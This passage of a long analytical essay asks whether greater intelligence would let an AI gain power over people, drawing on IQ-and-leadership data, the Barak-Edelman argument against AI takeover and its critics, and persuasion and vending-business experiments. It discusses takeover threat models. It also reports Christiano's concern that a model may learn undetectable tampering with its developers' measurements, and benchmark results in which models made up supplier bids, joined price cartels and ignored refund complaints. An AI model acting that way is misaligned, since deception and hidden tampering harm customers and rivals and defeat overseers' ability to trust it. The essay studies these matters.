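Selection can still turn a plateau in the whole population into a decline among managers. If ratings in the population levelled off at some IQ, extra intelligence above that point would not raise managers' ratings, but the cleverest managers' weaker social skills would lower them, even if nobody minded having a clever boss. The personality controls remove this effect only as far as the Big Five capture what firms look for. A study that tested people before their careers and collected ratings of those who later became managers would show how much selection had occurred, though it would still have no ratings for people who were never promoted.

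### Ratings and results

Subordinates can underrate a manager who gets excellent results. Antonakis and colleagues stress that they measured perceptions, and they expect intelligence to matter more for objective results and in senior posts. They quote Gibb's remark in a 1969 handbook chapter that "the crowd prefers to be ill-governed by people it can understand". Their evidence that intelligence helps at the top is a correlation of 0.55 between presidents' estimated IQs and historians' ratings, but this has the same hindsight problem as Simonton's other presidential data.

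Paul Sackett, who led the re-estimates of how well tests predict job performance, thought the study was a reason to find out what high-IQ leaders do that lowers their ratings. He told Scientific American that "Don't hire high-IQ leaders" would be the wrong conclusion.

Low ratings can still hurt a career. HEC Lausanne, the business school where Antonakis works, suggests that if firms promote people partly on ratings from subordinates and peers, they may pass over very intelligent managers who would do well in a more task-focused senior job. If so, very intelligent people should be rare at the top of companies. The data on Swedish executives are only a loose check on this, because boards may rely more on results than on ratings. But the heads of larger companies had higher test scores, and pay rose with intelligence even among executives with the top score.

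### Leading an abler group

Under the fourth model, a leader can be too intelligent for a particular group, but not for leadership in general. With an SD of 15, the best leader's IQ is about 18 points above the group's average. Swedish doctors average about 118, so the ideal head of a hospital department would have an IQ of about 136. Someone with an IQ of 145 would be best suited to leading a group that averages 127.

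The 18-point figure is based on the assumption that every group varies as much as the whole population, which is unlikely for a profession that selects on ability. If a group of researchers has an average IQ of 130 and an SD of only 10, and people can still follow someone up to 15 points above them, the peak is about 12 points above the average, at 142. The gap is smaller because someone in such a group needs only a small advantage to outscore nearly everyone.

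Antonakis and colleagues could not test whether the peak moves with the group's average intelligence, because they had no scores for the people being led. A test would require managers whose groups have clearly different averages. This is the most useful part of the theory to test, because a fixed limit at an IQ of 120 would affect an exceptionally able person very differently from a limit that depends on the group.

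### Simplifying the message

The peak exists only because some followers can't understand the leader. Simonton assumes that leaders speak at their own level, since a simplified message may sound condescending to less intelligent listeners and unsophisticated to more intelligent ones. If a leader could simplify without losing anyone's respect, comprehension would no longer limit influence. Antonakis and colleagues acknowledge that the first model would then apply, and more intelligence would always help.

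Being understood by more of the group, even if not all of it, makes a large difference. In the third model, a leader with an IQ of 130 scores +11 if listeners up to 15 points below can follow. If listeners up to 45 points below can follow, the score rises to +80, because 82% of the group then understands the explanation and only 2% are more intelligent than the leader. The IQ with the highest score also rises, from 118 to 126.

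There is some evidence that leaders lose little respect by being clear. In *Leader Communication Techniques*, leaders who seemed clearer also seemed more competent, with a correlation of 0.88. Clarity correlated at 0.53 with followers' endorsement of the leader. The high first correlation suggests that people hardly distinguish clarity from competence, and they may call a leader clear because they already think well of him. Clarity also differs from simplicity, since an expert audience can find a difficult argument clear.

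Antonakis recommends metaphor, which he thinks lets clever speakers show their intelligence and still connect with listeners. He gives Barack Obama as an example. But people with high test scores aren't automatically good at simplifying. Fradera suggests that very intelligent managers may find it hard to foresee what others will struggle with. A manager who has never had trouble reading a balance sheet may not notice which line has confused the sales team. She can adjust to each listener in private conversation, but a speech to the whole company has to satisfy the finance director and the warehouse staff at once.

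## The argument from human leaders to artificial minds

Swedish company heads and members of parliament outscore the average man by less than 20 IQ points. Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) use that fact to predict how much power a machine far more intelligent than any human could gain. The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman make the most detailed version of this argument in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022), which reprints part of the Swedish table of occupations. They think such a machine would be a superb engineer but would have little or no advantage as a chief executive, and so would be unlikely to take control of the world from people.

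### The steps of the argument

Barak and Edelman accept that AI systems will one day far outperform people in many fields, and that some may carry out plans lasting years. But people will have AI tools too, so the contest they consider is between a long-term AI system and people who use short-term ones. Short-term work is anything that people can judge on its own merits once it is finished, such as a bridge design or a piece of software. Leading a company or a country is long-term work, because nobody can assess a strategy with confidence until someone has carried it out. The argument then runs as follows:

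1. The main advantage of AI systems over people will be the ability to process large amounts of information quickly, which IQ scores approximate in humans.
2. If this ability were the key to leading companies or countries, leaders would come from the top 0.1% of scorers, about 3 SDs above the mean.
3. Swedish politicians and chief executives average less than 1 SD above the mean, which is lower than doctors, lawyers and economists.
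4. Extra ability to process information therefore brings diminishing returns in long-term strategy.
5. A machine with far more of this ability would gain little in long-term strategy over people with short-term AI tools.

Most replies dispute step 4, which infers an ability's value from who holds a job, or step 5, which extends a finding about humans beyond the human range.

Barak and Edelman illustrate the conclusion with two ways of running a company. In the first, an AI adviser proposes decisions and explains how each would improve a figure people can check, such as market share, and a human decides. In the second, an AI chief executive follows a strategy that has no short explanation, much as a chess program may give up its queen because of a vast tree of later moves. The board would have to trust it blindly for years. Barak and Edelman doubt that boards would, since people argue even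 about how good human chief executives are.

### Chaos and limited prediction

Test scores alone don't explain why returns should diminish. Barak and Edelman argue that they do because the world is too unpredictable for elaborate long-term plans. Weather forecasters with powerful computers easily beat a simple rule of thumb a few days ahead, but a month ahead they do hardly better than the seasonal average. Barak and Edelman expect the same in business and politics, where the outcome depends on many people who are hard to predict.

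A little mathematics shows why more ability helps so slowly. Suppose a forecaster starts with an error e, the error doubles every two days, and the forecast is useless once the error reaches L. The forecast then lasts for

T = 2 × log₂(L / e) days.

Halving the initial error extends the forecast by two days, and making it a thousand times smaller extends it by only about 20. Barak and Edelman say their argument doesn't require companies and countries to be chaotic in this strict sense, only that no one can predict them beyond some point.

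But a limit on forecasting doesn't prevent a good forecaster from succeeding over the long term. A general who can predict three days ahead, against an opponent who can predict two, can keep that advantage by making a new plan every morning. Small advantages also accumulate. If a company's decisions make it grow 1% more each week than a rival that started at the same size, it will be 68% larger than the rival after a year, without having predicted anything more than a week ahead.

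Barak and Edelman can reply that a human-run company would get the same weekly gains from its AI tools. Critics have answered that if a human chief executive, who can read perhaps 1,000 pages a day, has to read everything the tools discover, a mind that could take in far more should do better. If she doesn't have to read it all, they argue, the tools are effectively running the company. In chess, teams of a human and a program used to beat programs playing alone. Barak and Edelman note that nobody seems to have held a major tournament for such teams since AlphaZero appeared, presumably because the human would have nothing to add. The same may not happen in business, which is far less predictable than chess, but the example shows that a human with AI tools won't necessarily remain a match for AI alone.

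The room for improvement also depends on the task. Grace (2022) calls this headroom in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, a list of weak points in the argument that AI could destroy humanity. Noughts and crosses has none, because people already play it perfectly, and forks can't get much better either. She doubts that AI will predict the weather much further ahead than people do. Headroom is greater in work limited by thinking time, and in contests, where a small advantage can be worth a lot however good both sides already are. Elections and takeover battles are contests. A candidate with 51% of the votes gets the whole office, so diminishing returns in the quality of a campaign needn't mean diminishing returns in power.

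Barak and Edelman also expected that it would be hard to train AI systems for long tasks. If every step of a task carries a 1% risk of a dead end, about 37% of attempts at a 100-step task succeed, but only about one in 23,000 at a 1,000-step task, so a system that learns from its successes would have almost nothing to learn from. But AI systems have improved quickly at longer tasks. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures tasks by how long they take a skilled person and estimates the length at which a model succeeds half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, gives 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, which was released in March 2023. By May 2026, METR's figure for Claude Mythos Preview was at least 16 hours. Most of METR's tests are software tasks with a clear test of success, so they are short-term work by Barak and Edelman's definition. The growth is evidence against a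 barrier at a few hours, but it doesn't show that AI systems can plan for years.

### What executives' test scores can support

The top 0.1% is an extremely strict standard for leaders' intelligence, because if success correlates only modestly with intelligence, even the most successful people will have moderate average scores. Members of the Swedish parliament rank about 4.1 SDs above the mean in political success. For their intelligence scores to average in the top 0.1%, or about 3 SDs above the mean, the correlation between the two would have to be 3 / 4.1, or 0.73. Even education correlates with intelligence at only 0.56 in Strenze's data. Doctors also fall short of the standard, averaging 1.2 SDs above the mean, yet Barak and Edelman count medicine among the occupations that need high cognitive skills.

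The gap between doctors and politicians may also exist only because medical schools select on grades, while parties and boards don't. How people are selected may have little to do with how much intelligence helps them in the job.

Some of the table's figures even support the opposite conclusion. Barak and Edelman treat a job as longer-term if its decisions involve more people as well as more time. By that standard, running a company with 250 employees is a longer-term job than running one with 20. Heads of companies with at least 250 employees score nearly half a standard deviation higher than heads of companies with 10 to 24.

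Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, called the inference from executives' scores the weakest point of the essay. He gave four reasons why chief executives might not have the very highest IQs even if cognitive ability matters a great deal to their work:

- Competent chief executives are in fact quite intelligent, though not at the extreme.
- There are many cognitive abilities, which correlate only modestly, so the person who is best at running a company is seldom the one with the best test score.
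- Executives rely on a huge amount of experience as well as ability.
- Companies don't always choose the people who would perform best.

Christiano concluded that the scores provide almost no evidence about how much cognition helps a chief executive, and even less about how much it helps with long-term planning in general. He agreed with Barak and Edelman that AI's comparative advantage would probably lie in short, well-defined tasks. He disagreed mainly about where long-term goals come from. He argued that if developers punish an AI system whenever they catch it tampering with their measurements, it may learn to tamper only in ways they will never discover, which requires it to care about the distant future.

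His reasons are good, but he also suggested that executives' high pay is evidence that their cognitive ability has major effects on their companies. High pay is weak evidence of that, because in Gabaix and Landier's model, tiny differences in talent are enough to produce it.

Barak and Edelman had anticipated part of the criticism, conceding in a footnote that companies might all do better with more intelligent chief executives. But companies pay chief executives so much that it seems implausible for them to keep overlooking better candidates. A shortage of very intelligent men can't explain why companies don't choose them more often. Among the 1.27 million Swedish men in Adams and colleagues' data, about 1,700 should have an IQ above 145, enough to fill the 148 posts at the largest companies more than ten times over. Boards evidently don't think such an IQ is worth giving up experience or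 skill with people. But boards are choosing among human candidates, and a machine might not face the same trade-off.

### Whether charisma counts as intelligence

In a chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), who has long warned that AI could destroy humanity, suggests that the word "intelligence" makes most people picture a starving professor with an IQ of 160 and a billionaire chief executive with an IQ of 120. They conclude that intelligence can't be very important. He answers that the executive's advantages, such as enthusiasm and social skill, also come from the brain. *Isn't intelligence overrated?*, part of the online supplement to his and Nate Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, defines intelligence as what separates humans from mice, not nerds from jocks.

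Data on Swedish executives partly support his view. The median head of a large company ranks in the top 17% of men on the cognitive test alone, but in the top 5% when the test is combined with height and a psychologist's rating of character.

Barak and Edelman accept that there is more to intelligence than IQ, but argue that AI's particular advantage will be in processing information, which is the part IQ approximates. They are especially sceptical about social manipulation, and point out that a large advantage in intelligence is little help in talking a dog out of its bone. The dog is a doubtful example because, although talking fails, people often get the bone by offering meat, and they also decide where the dog lives and whether it breeds.

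If "intelligence" covers charm, persistence and judgment as well as reasoning, as in Yudkowsky's definition, then a study of IQ can't show whether its returns are high or low. Anyone who predicts that a machine will have all these abilities also needs separate evidence for each. Experiments on persuasion provide some of that evidence.

### Patel on authority and trust

In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, Dwarkesh Patel (2026), who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, reaches a conclusion similar to Barak and Edelman's without relying on chaos. He had been defining intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals in many different areas. Someone pointed out that by this definition the most intelligent people alive would be Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin, and the most intelligent person in history would be Stalin. If intelligence instead means skill with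 abstract ideas, the most powerful people are clearly not the most intelligent.

Patel argues that power comes mainly from having the authority and trust to make many people work together. Trump is powerful because hundreds of millions of people consider the American government legitimate, and it gives him a great deal of authority. Patel claims that developers now make AI systems more intelligent by training them for valuable tasks such as coding, and that skill at those tasks has little to do with power. He doesn't deny that an AI system could seek power, or that a digital mind could have a politician's skills.

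The puzzle about Stalin is easy to answer because an office is a resource, and people with more resources achieve more of their goals at the same level of ability. A fair comparison would ask what each person could achieve from the same starting position. Intelligence can also still matter a lot for power even if the most powerful people aren't the most intelligent. None of the 148 heads of large Swedish companies scored in the bottom fifth on the cognitive test. Among Swedish men, an extra SD of intelligence raised the chance of running a company about two and a half times as much as an extra SD of height. At least for running a company, this counts against Patel's suggestion that intelligence may be even less correlated with extreme power than height is.

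Authority is a better objection, because no amount of reasoning ability automatically confers it. Grace similarly argues that AI systems don't own property or vote, and that people have good reason to distrust them because nobody can yet verify what they will do. She thinks humans could keep these advantages for a long time by refusing to share them. But people can hand over authority willingly. An AI system that could talk privately with every voter would have a way of winning trust that no human candidate has, and a company that lets its AI system control purchasing and hiring has given it power without an election. Patel's argument therefore shows that power depends on what people allow, but doesn't establish how much they will allow.

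### Returns to individuals and returns to groups

Patel also argues that intelligence benefits groups more than it benefits individuals. He gives the example of Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine but died in poverty. Britain had many people like Trevithick, and they helped it build an empire.

Patel takes this idea from the economist Garett Jones. In *Hive Mind*, Jones describes what he calls the paradox of IQ: differences in IQ within a country are associated with modest differences in wages, while differences in average scores between countries are associated with massive differences in productivity. Instituto Strom's *Hive Mind* (2018), an interview about the book, gives figures of about 1% higher wages for each IQ point between individuals and about 6% higher output for each point between nations. A 10-point gap would then be associated with about 10% more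 pay for a person but nearly 80% more output for a country.

*IQ in the Production Function* (Jones and Schneider, 2010) used data on immigrants to the United States to isolate the effect of intelligence on workers' own productivity. Immigrants from different countries work in the same economy there, so their home countries' institutions can't explain the differences in their wages. Each extra point in the home country's average IQ was associated with 1% higher wages, the same increase as for an extra IQ point between individuals. At that rate, the effect on workers' own productivity would explain only about a sixth of the world's inequality in log income. Jones attributes much of the rest to the benefits that intelligent people bring to those around them. *Jones on IQ and productivity*, a blog post that quotes one of his abstracts, lists four: higher saving, more cooperation, support for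 market-oriented policies, and the ability to use valuable technologies that are easily spoiled by mistakes.

The last of these is the easiest to quantify. Suppose six workers each do one step of making a product, and one mistake at any step ruins it. If each worker gets the step right with probability q, q⁶ of the products will be good. Output rises by 1% if one worker becomes 1% more reliable, and by 1.01⁶ − 1, or about 6%, if all six do. Economists call this O-ring production, after the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. Bryan Caplan's *Coolest Macro Paper I've Seen in Years* describes a model in which Jones uses O-ring production to explain why wages differ so little within a country. In the model, the best workers' productivity in an O-ring sector sets the country's general level of wages, and workers who aren't skilled enough for that sector do other jobs in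 the same economy.

There are several reasons to doubt that IQ is six times as valuable to nations as to individuals:

- The national scores are poor. The best-known collection relied on small or unrepresentative samples for many countries, and filled gaps with the scores of neighbouring countries.
- Wealth can raise test scores through better food, health care and schooling. In an early working paper, Jones presents evidence that little of the link comes about this way, but schooling clearly does raise scores.
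- Countries differ in much besides intelligence. North and South Korea had similar populations in 1945 and now have vastly different incomes.
- The return to individuals may be higher than 1%. *IQ and Permanent Income*, a blog post that averages the earnings of Americans in the 1979 youth survey, puts it at 2.5% per point. The national return would then be only about two and a half times as high.

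Patel compares correlations, which are a poor guide to whether groups gain more from intelligence than individuals do. Luck largely cancels out in an average over millions of people, so national averages would correlate more strongly than individual scores even if nobody's intelligence benefited anyone else. The comparison between 1% and 6% avoids this problem, but it is only as reliable as the national data.

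If Jones is right, his findings are hardly reassuring about AI. A person who becomes more reliable improves one of six steps, but a company can use the same AI model for all six and gain the full 6%. Patel himself expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else by ordinary commercial means. He denies only that a single AI system would do it by outthinking everyone. That difference may not matter much to people who worry about losing control to AI.

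### Speed and copies

Human studies also can't measure the effects of abilities that no human has. An AI developer can run as many copies of a model as the available computers allow, and can run them faster than human thought. A reply published with a copy of Patel's essay on the Effective Altruism Forum describes a scenario in which thousands of nearly identical copies work towards the same goals. Human organisations have to combine people with different skills and aims, so power goes to whoever can direct them. The copies might need no such leader, and each could combine a physicist's understanding with a politician's feel for people.

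AI systems can also take in far more of what other people have learned. Barak and Edelman estimate that a worker reads or hears about 2 million tokens (words or parts of words) a year, while future AI systems will train on about a trillion. They say this equals what a worker takes in over 5 million years, but their figures give 500,000. Christiano gives experience as one reason why executives don't have the highest IQs. A machine could have some knowledge of many more careers than any executive, though reading about a negotiation doesn't give it the same experience as conducting one.

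Speed has a limit that computer scientists know as Amdahl's law. If a share p of a project is thinking, and a machine thinks s times as fast as people do, the whole project goes faster by a factor of

1 / (1 − p + p / s).

Suppose four fifths of a project is thinking and the rest is waiting for experiments, deliveries and other people's decisions. A machine that thinks 100 times as fast finishes it about 4.8 times as fast, and no machine could do it more than five times as fast. Taking power probably involves a lot of waiting for other people.

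Grace adds that society achieves far more than any individual. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took around 100,000 people several years, even with the mathematician John von Neumann working on it. A single machine somewhat more intelligent than a person would not match such a project. She grants that a large number of machines might, and guesses that AI systems would be better than people at coordinating and at learning from what humanity already knows. How many copies exist and whom they work for may therefore matter more than how intelligent each one is.

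### Minds beyond the human range

Even a single machine might be so far from any human that comparisons between people are useless. Yudkowsky holds that the range from the village idiot to Einstein fits into a small dot on the scale from amoeba to human. Studying a few people inside that dot would then be an extreme case of range restriction. People control the fate of lions and mice, which differ from us far more than any two people differ from each other.

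Grace gives two reasons for doubt. First, people vary widely in chess ability. By her rough figures, the best and worst players are about 2,000 points apart on the Elo rating scale, while the gap between amateurs and random moves is somewhere between 400 and 2,800 points. Computers reached amateur level in the 1950s but did not beat the world champion until 1997. Second, greater intelligence doesn't always give one animal species control over another. Elephants, for example, don't control gnats. She attributes human success mostly to sharing and storing discoveries. A Stone Age genius might have struggled all day to fetch a pot of water, while an average American today can order drinks from other continents.

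The chess example supports Yudkowsky as well as Grace. Chess software took decades to progress through the human range, which suggests that the range is wide, but it kept improving after it reached the top. Barak and Edelman themselves say that the best players now have no meaningful chance against software on an ordinary laptop.

When readers suggested that the benefits of intelligence might jump beyond the human range, Barak said he couldn't rule it out. An IQ of 140 might be hardly better than 120 for a chief executive, and yet an IQ of 1,000 might make a real difference. But he saw no evidence for such a jump, and ample evidence that processing information helps with medium-term tasks. He and Edelman also have a theoretical reason not to expect one. Computer scientists call a machine universal if it can carry out any computation, given enough time and memory. Once a system is universal,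 what it can do depends on its total resources rather than the complexity of its parts. Barak and Edelman think humanity passed a similar point with language, printing and the internet, so that what people achieve together no longer depends on how clever any one of them is.

Universality is weaker support than it seems because it doesn't guarantee speed. A machine from the 1950s can in principle run any modern program, but might need longer than a human lifetime to finish. If resources are what matter, a machine with vastly more of them could still have a decisive advantage. Barak's example of 120 and 140 also doesn't fit the Swedish executives, whose pay rises with intelligence in nearly a straight line up to the highest scores the test can distinguish. He is right that there is no evidence of a jump, but there is also no evidence that the benefits of intelligence level off beyond the human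 range.

### A straight line to +10 SDs

A worked example shows how little the human data can settle. Suppose that the correlation between intelligence and income is 0.3 and that the logarithm of income has an SD of 0.7. (Logarithms turn percentage differences into equal steps.) The slope of the line is the correlation times this SD:

0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 log points for each SD of intelligence.

Each additional SD of intelligence goes with an increase of 0.21 in log income, or about 23% more income (e^0.21 ≈ 1.23). If this linear relationship continued, a mind 10 SDs above the mean would earn about eight times as much as a typical person (e^2.1 ≈ 8).

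Income can rise steeply with intelligence even though intelligence accounts for only 9% of the variance in income, because that share also depends on everything else that affects income. If luck became more important and doubled the SD of log income to 1.4, while the effect of intelligence stayed the same, the correlation would halve to 0.15 and intelligence would account for only 2% of the variance. The slope would still be 0.21, so the mind at +10 SDs would still earn eight times as much.

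The correlation also depends on how much people differ in intelligence. At present the rest of the variation in log income has an SD of 0.67. If intelligence varied ten times as much and the slope stayed the same, the correlation would be

2.1 / √(2.1² + 0.67²) = 0.95.

In that population, intelligence would explain almost all the variation in income, even though a given increase in intelligence would raise income by exactly as much as it does now. The sound part of Yudkowsky's reply is that the correlation among humans is low partly because humans are so alike in intelligence.

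However, nothing justifies the straight line. The table shows four curves that are identical up to an IQ of 145 (3 SDs above the mean) and differ beyond it.

| Slope above +3 SDs | Log points at +10 SDs | Income compared with a typical person |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles to 0.42 | 3.57 | 36 times |
| Stays at 0.21 | 2.10 | 8 times |
| Halves with each further SD | 0.84 | 2.3 times |
| Drops to zero | 0.63 | 1.9 times |

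So few people have IQs above 145 that it is hard to tell these curves apart using existing studies. "+10 SDs" isn't well defined, since an IQ of 250 would mean ranking first among about 10²³ people, far more than have ever lived. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) himself treats the related matter of the returns from using intelligence to improve intelligence further as a set of open questions.

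The slope is uncertain within the human range too. The lowest defensible estimate of the causal effect is 0.1 SD of income per SD of intelligence. At that slope, a straight-line extrapolation to +10 SDs of intelligence gives only twice a typical income.

Earning eight times a typical income would not let someone dominate the world. The heads of large Swedish companies earn more than that, about 12.5 times as much as ordinary men. In politics, where the correlation is about 0.2, a straight-line extrapolation would give someone at +10 SDs about a 3% chance of a seat in the Swedish parliament. That is more than 500 times the ordinary chance, but most such people would still never be elected. These extrapolations describe one extra person with a single career, who works at human speed and competes under the usual rules. An AI system that runs in thousands of copies is not in that position, so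 neither the eightfold income nor the 3% chance is a forecast of what it could gain.

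## AI systems tested at persuasion and at running a business

Experiments can replace some of this extrapolation. Researchers have measured how well AI systems change people's opinions, ask them for donations and run small shops. If influence or profit rises steeply with general ability, larger and newer models should do much better than smaller and older ones.

### Model size and single messages

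In *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion with large language models* (2024), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 24 models write messages of about 200 words on ten American political issues. The 25,982 American adults who took part read a message by a model, a message by human researchers, or nothing, and then gave their opinion.

The usual measure of a model's size is its number of parameters, the values that training adjusts. For a model with N billion parameters, the average reader's opinion moved towards the message by

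5.77 + 1.26 × ln(N / 37.9) percentage points.

Each doubling of a model's size adds 0.87 points (1.26 × ln 2), so going from 1 to 2 billion parameters adds as much as going from 150 to 300 billion.

Even this formula seems to overestimate how persuasive the largest models are. It predicts a gap of 4.7 points between a model with 7 billion parameters and one with 300 billion, the size that Hackenburg and colleagues assumed for the two leading commercial models of the time. In direct comparisons, neither commercial model was significantly more persuasive than a model with about 7 billion parameters, and no model significantly outperformed the human writers.

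The likely reason is that small models often wrote garbled text or drifted off topic, while the leading models already had perfect marks for coherence and relevance. Once the researchers accounted for this, size no longer clearly mattered. A short message therefore seems to have little headroom, in Grace's sense, at least for models not trained to persuade.

### Conversation, training and prompting

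A model has more room to improve at persuasion when it can answer objections. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with one of 19 models for an average of nine minutes. A conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4o moved opinions 41% more than a written message from the same model.

Scale again helped modestly. Models trained with ten times as much computation moved opinions by 1.6 points more. Among commercial models, which their developers had trained further in different ways, the estimated difference was only 0.3 points, and the true difference could easily be zero. GPT-4o moved opinions by 11.8 points, more than GPT-4.5 (10.5) and Grok 3 (9.1), which are probably much larger models.

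Later training made more difference than added computation. Two versions of GPT-4o that apparently differed only in later training were 3.5 points apart. Based on the fitted line, a hundredfold increase in computation would add 3.2 points.

Hackenburg and colleagues also tried to train for persuasion directly. They used more than 56,000 conversations to build a second model that predicted how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn the chatbot drafted at least twelve replies, and the second model picked the one it rated most persuasive. This raised the effect of a small model with 8 billion parameters from about 6 points to about 9, matching the older version of GPT-4o. Commercial models gained much less, perhaps because their drafts were too similar for the choice to matter.

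Simply telling the AI to supply facts and evidence shifted listeners' views by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 points for telling it just to be as persuasive as possible. Tailoring the argument to each listener's views and background added less than half a point.

Models tended to be more persuasive when they made more checkable claims, but those claims were less accurate. When the newer GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Telling a model to invent its facts didn't make it more persuasive, so the errors were probably a by-product of making more claims.

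### Debate champions and fundraisers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compares models with people who are good at persuasion, which the evidence above does not. These people were debaters who had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for a top prize of £1,000. The table shows how far each group moved opinions in a text conversation, compared with a chat about something non-political.

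| Human persuaders | Number | Shift in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best tenth from an online persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI systems moved opinions by about 12.9 points on average. The last row uses the AI result from the coaching experiment alone, which was slightly higher. During coaching, debaters could practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Their improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

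The AI beat the coached debaters mostly by writing more and faster. Its replies averaged 294 words and took less than a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and it only tied with them. At that length and speed, it was still about 5 points more persuasive than an ordinary online worker, and writing more and faster added another 4 points.

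The set-up may exaggerate that second part. Human persuaders couldn't paste in prepared text or type while waiting for an answer, and a real campaign would let its staff do both. Strangers typing to each other also lack the trust that people already have in a friend or a doctor.

These results overturn one conclusion of the 2024 message experiment, that models reach human persuasiveness and then stall, because in conversation they surpass it. They don't overturn the finding about model size, because nobody compared small models with large ones this time, and an AI limited to short messages again did no better than skilled people. Newer models don't seem to be much more persuasive than older ones. GPT-4o had already reached 11.8 points in the 2025 study, though the issues and comparison groups were different.

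In the last experiment, Claude Opus 4.6, a model made by the AI company Anthropic, competed for donations with 18 canvassers from a firm that had spent seven years raising funds for the charity Save the Children. After the conversation, participants could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. The AI raised 21.3 pence more per person than a neutral chat did, and the canvassers raised 6.6 pence more.

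That is the source of the claim that AI was more than three times as effective. The AI's lead of 14.7 pence is well established, but the ratio is uncertain because the canvassers' effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. With the same lead, the AI would be about 11 times as effective at the low end of that range and little more than twice as effective at the high end. It is also easier to give away a pound just received from a researcher than to donate monthly from one's wages.

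Most of the effects faded. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, typically ten months after the political conversations. Among those who answered, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation after four and a half months.

### Better conversations and more of them

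An AI system can gain influence by arguing better in each conversation or by holding more conversations. The experiments measured only how persuasive the AI was in each conversation. In a single conversation, it moved opinions about 1.6 times as far as an elite debater did (12.9 versus 8.3).

The second advantage could be far larger. The median conversation in the political experiments lasted 14 minutes, so a debater could hold about 34 in an eight-hour day. Ten thousand copies of a model could hold about 340,000 in the same time. Even if each copy were the slowed-down AI, which argued no better than a coached debater, together they would have 10,000 times one debater's total effect.

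People's willingness to talk would limit a campaign long before the number of copies of the model did. The participants had signed up for paid surveys. If one person in a hundred agreed to a 14-minute political chat with a stranger, a campaign would have to approach 34 million people, about half the population of the United Kingdom, to get that one day's 340,000 conversations. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that messages usually differ much more in how many people see them than in how persuasive they are. A party with a weaker model but a better contact list might therefore win.

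Participants also didn't hear from the other side. In an election, a voter might talk to opposing parties' AIs, and the two effects could largely cancel out. The advantage would then go to whichever side reached more people or spoke last, or possibly to the companies that supply both sides' models, since they can decide which positions a model will argue for. And changing someone's view of a policy doesn't give anyone the power to enact it, which matters if power rests on authority and trust, as Patel argues.

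### A simulated vending company

Running a business takes longer than a conversation, and the results can be measured in money. In *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), a language model manages a simulated vending machine. It can email suppliers, research products and check its stock and balance. It instructs a second program to do the physical work of filling the machine, collecting the cash and setting the prices.

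Andon Labs, the company behind the test, later made it harder. In the new version, some suppliers cheat, deliveries fail and customers demand refunds, according to *Vending-Bench 2*, a page by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Each model runs the business for a simulated year, and its score is its final balance, averaged over five runs. An earlier summary of the leaderboard, *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, gives the following balances. The last column compares them with the $63,000 that Andon Labs thinks a strong human strategy could reach.

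| Model | Final balance | Share of the human estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | $7,204 | 11% |
| GPT-5.4 | $6,144 | 10% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | $5,940 | 9% |
| GLM-5.1 | $5,634 | 9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | $5,478 | 9% |

The human figure is an estimate, not an average from people who ran the simulation, and the people who made it know the simulation better than any player would. A manager new to the task might earn much less. But even a third of the estimate would be far more than these models earned.

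Claude Opus 5 has since set a record balance of $11,182 in a version of the test where models compete. According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*, it made up bids from suppliers, broke agreements with rival agents and ignored complaints that should have led to refunds. Rivals change the market, so this balance isn't strictly comparable with those in the table.

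Profit seems to follow general ability only loosely. Models' balances have grown over several generations, but a newer model doesn't always earn more than the one before. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 did worse than earlier models, but took part in fewer price cartels and showed none of the deception seen before. Part of the earlier models' profit may therefore have come from cheating, which could drive away a real business's customers or get it sued.

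Cheating doesn't guarantee profit, however. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes Claude Fable 5 returning to the earlier models' bad habits. Yet Distill Intelligence, a news aggregator and not a strong source, reports that the model underperformed. A better test of whether more intelligent models earn more would compare profits with general test scores across many models, holding their conduct constant.

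*AutoVend* (2026) tested five AI agents at managing a network of vending machines in which every restocking visit costs money. Four of the five did worse than a program that followed fixed rules for managing stock. Such a program needs no intelligence to follow a rule like "refill when ten cans are left", and it applies the rule every time. Someone who already has a good rule for running a routine business may therefore gain little by replacing it with an intelligent agent.

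### A real shop in an office

Real customers are harder to deal with than simulated ones. In *Project Vend*, Anthropic let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. The shop consisted of a fridge, some baskets and an iPad for payment. The model, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and answered customers' messages, while staff from Andon Labs restocked the shop.

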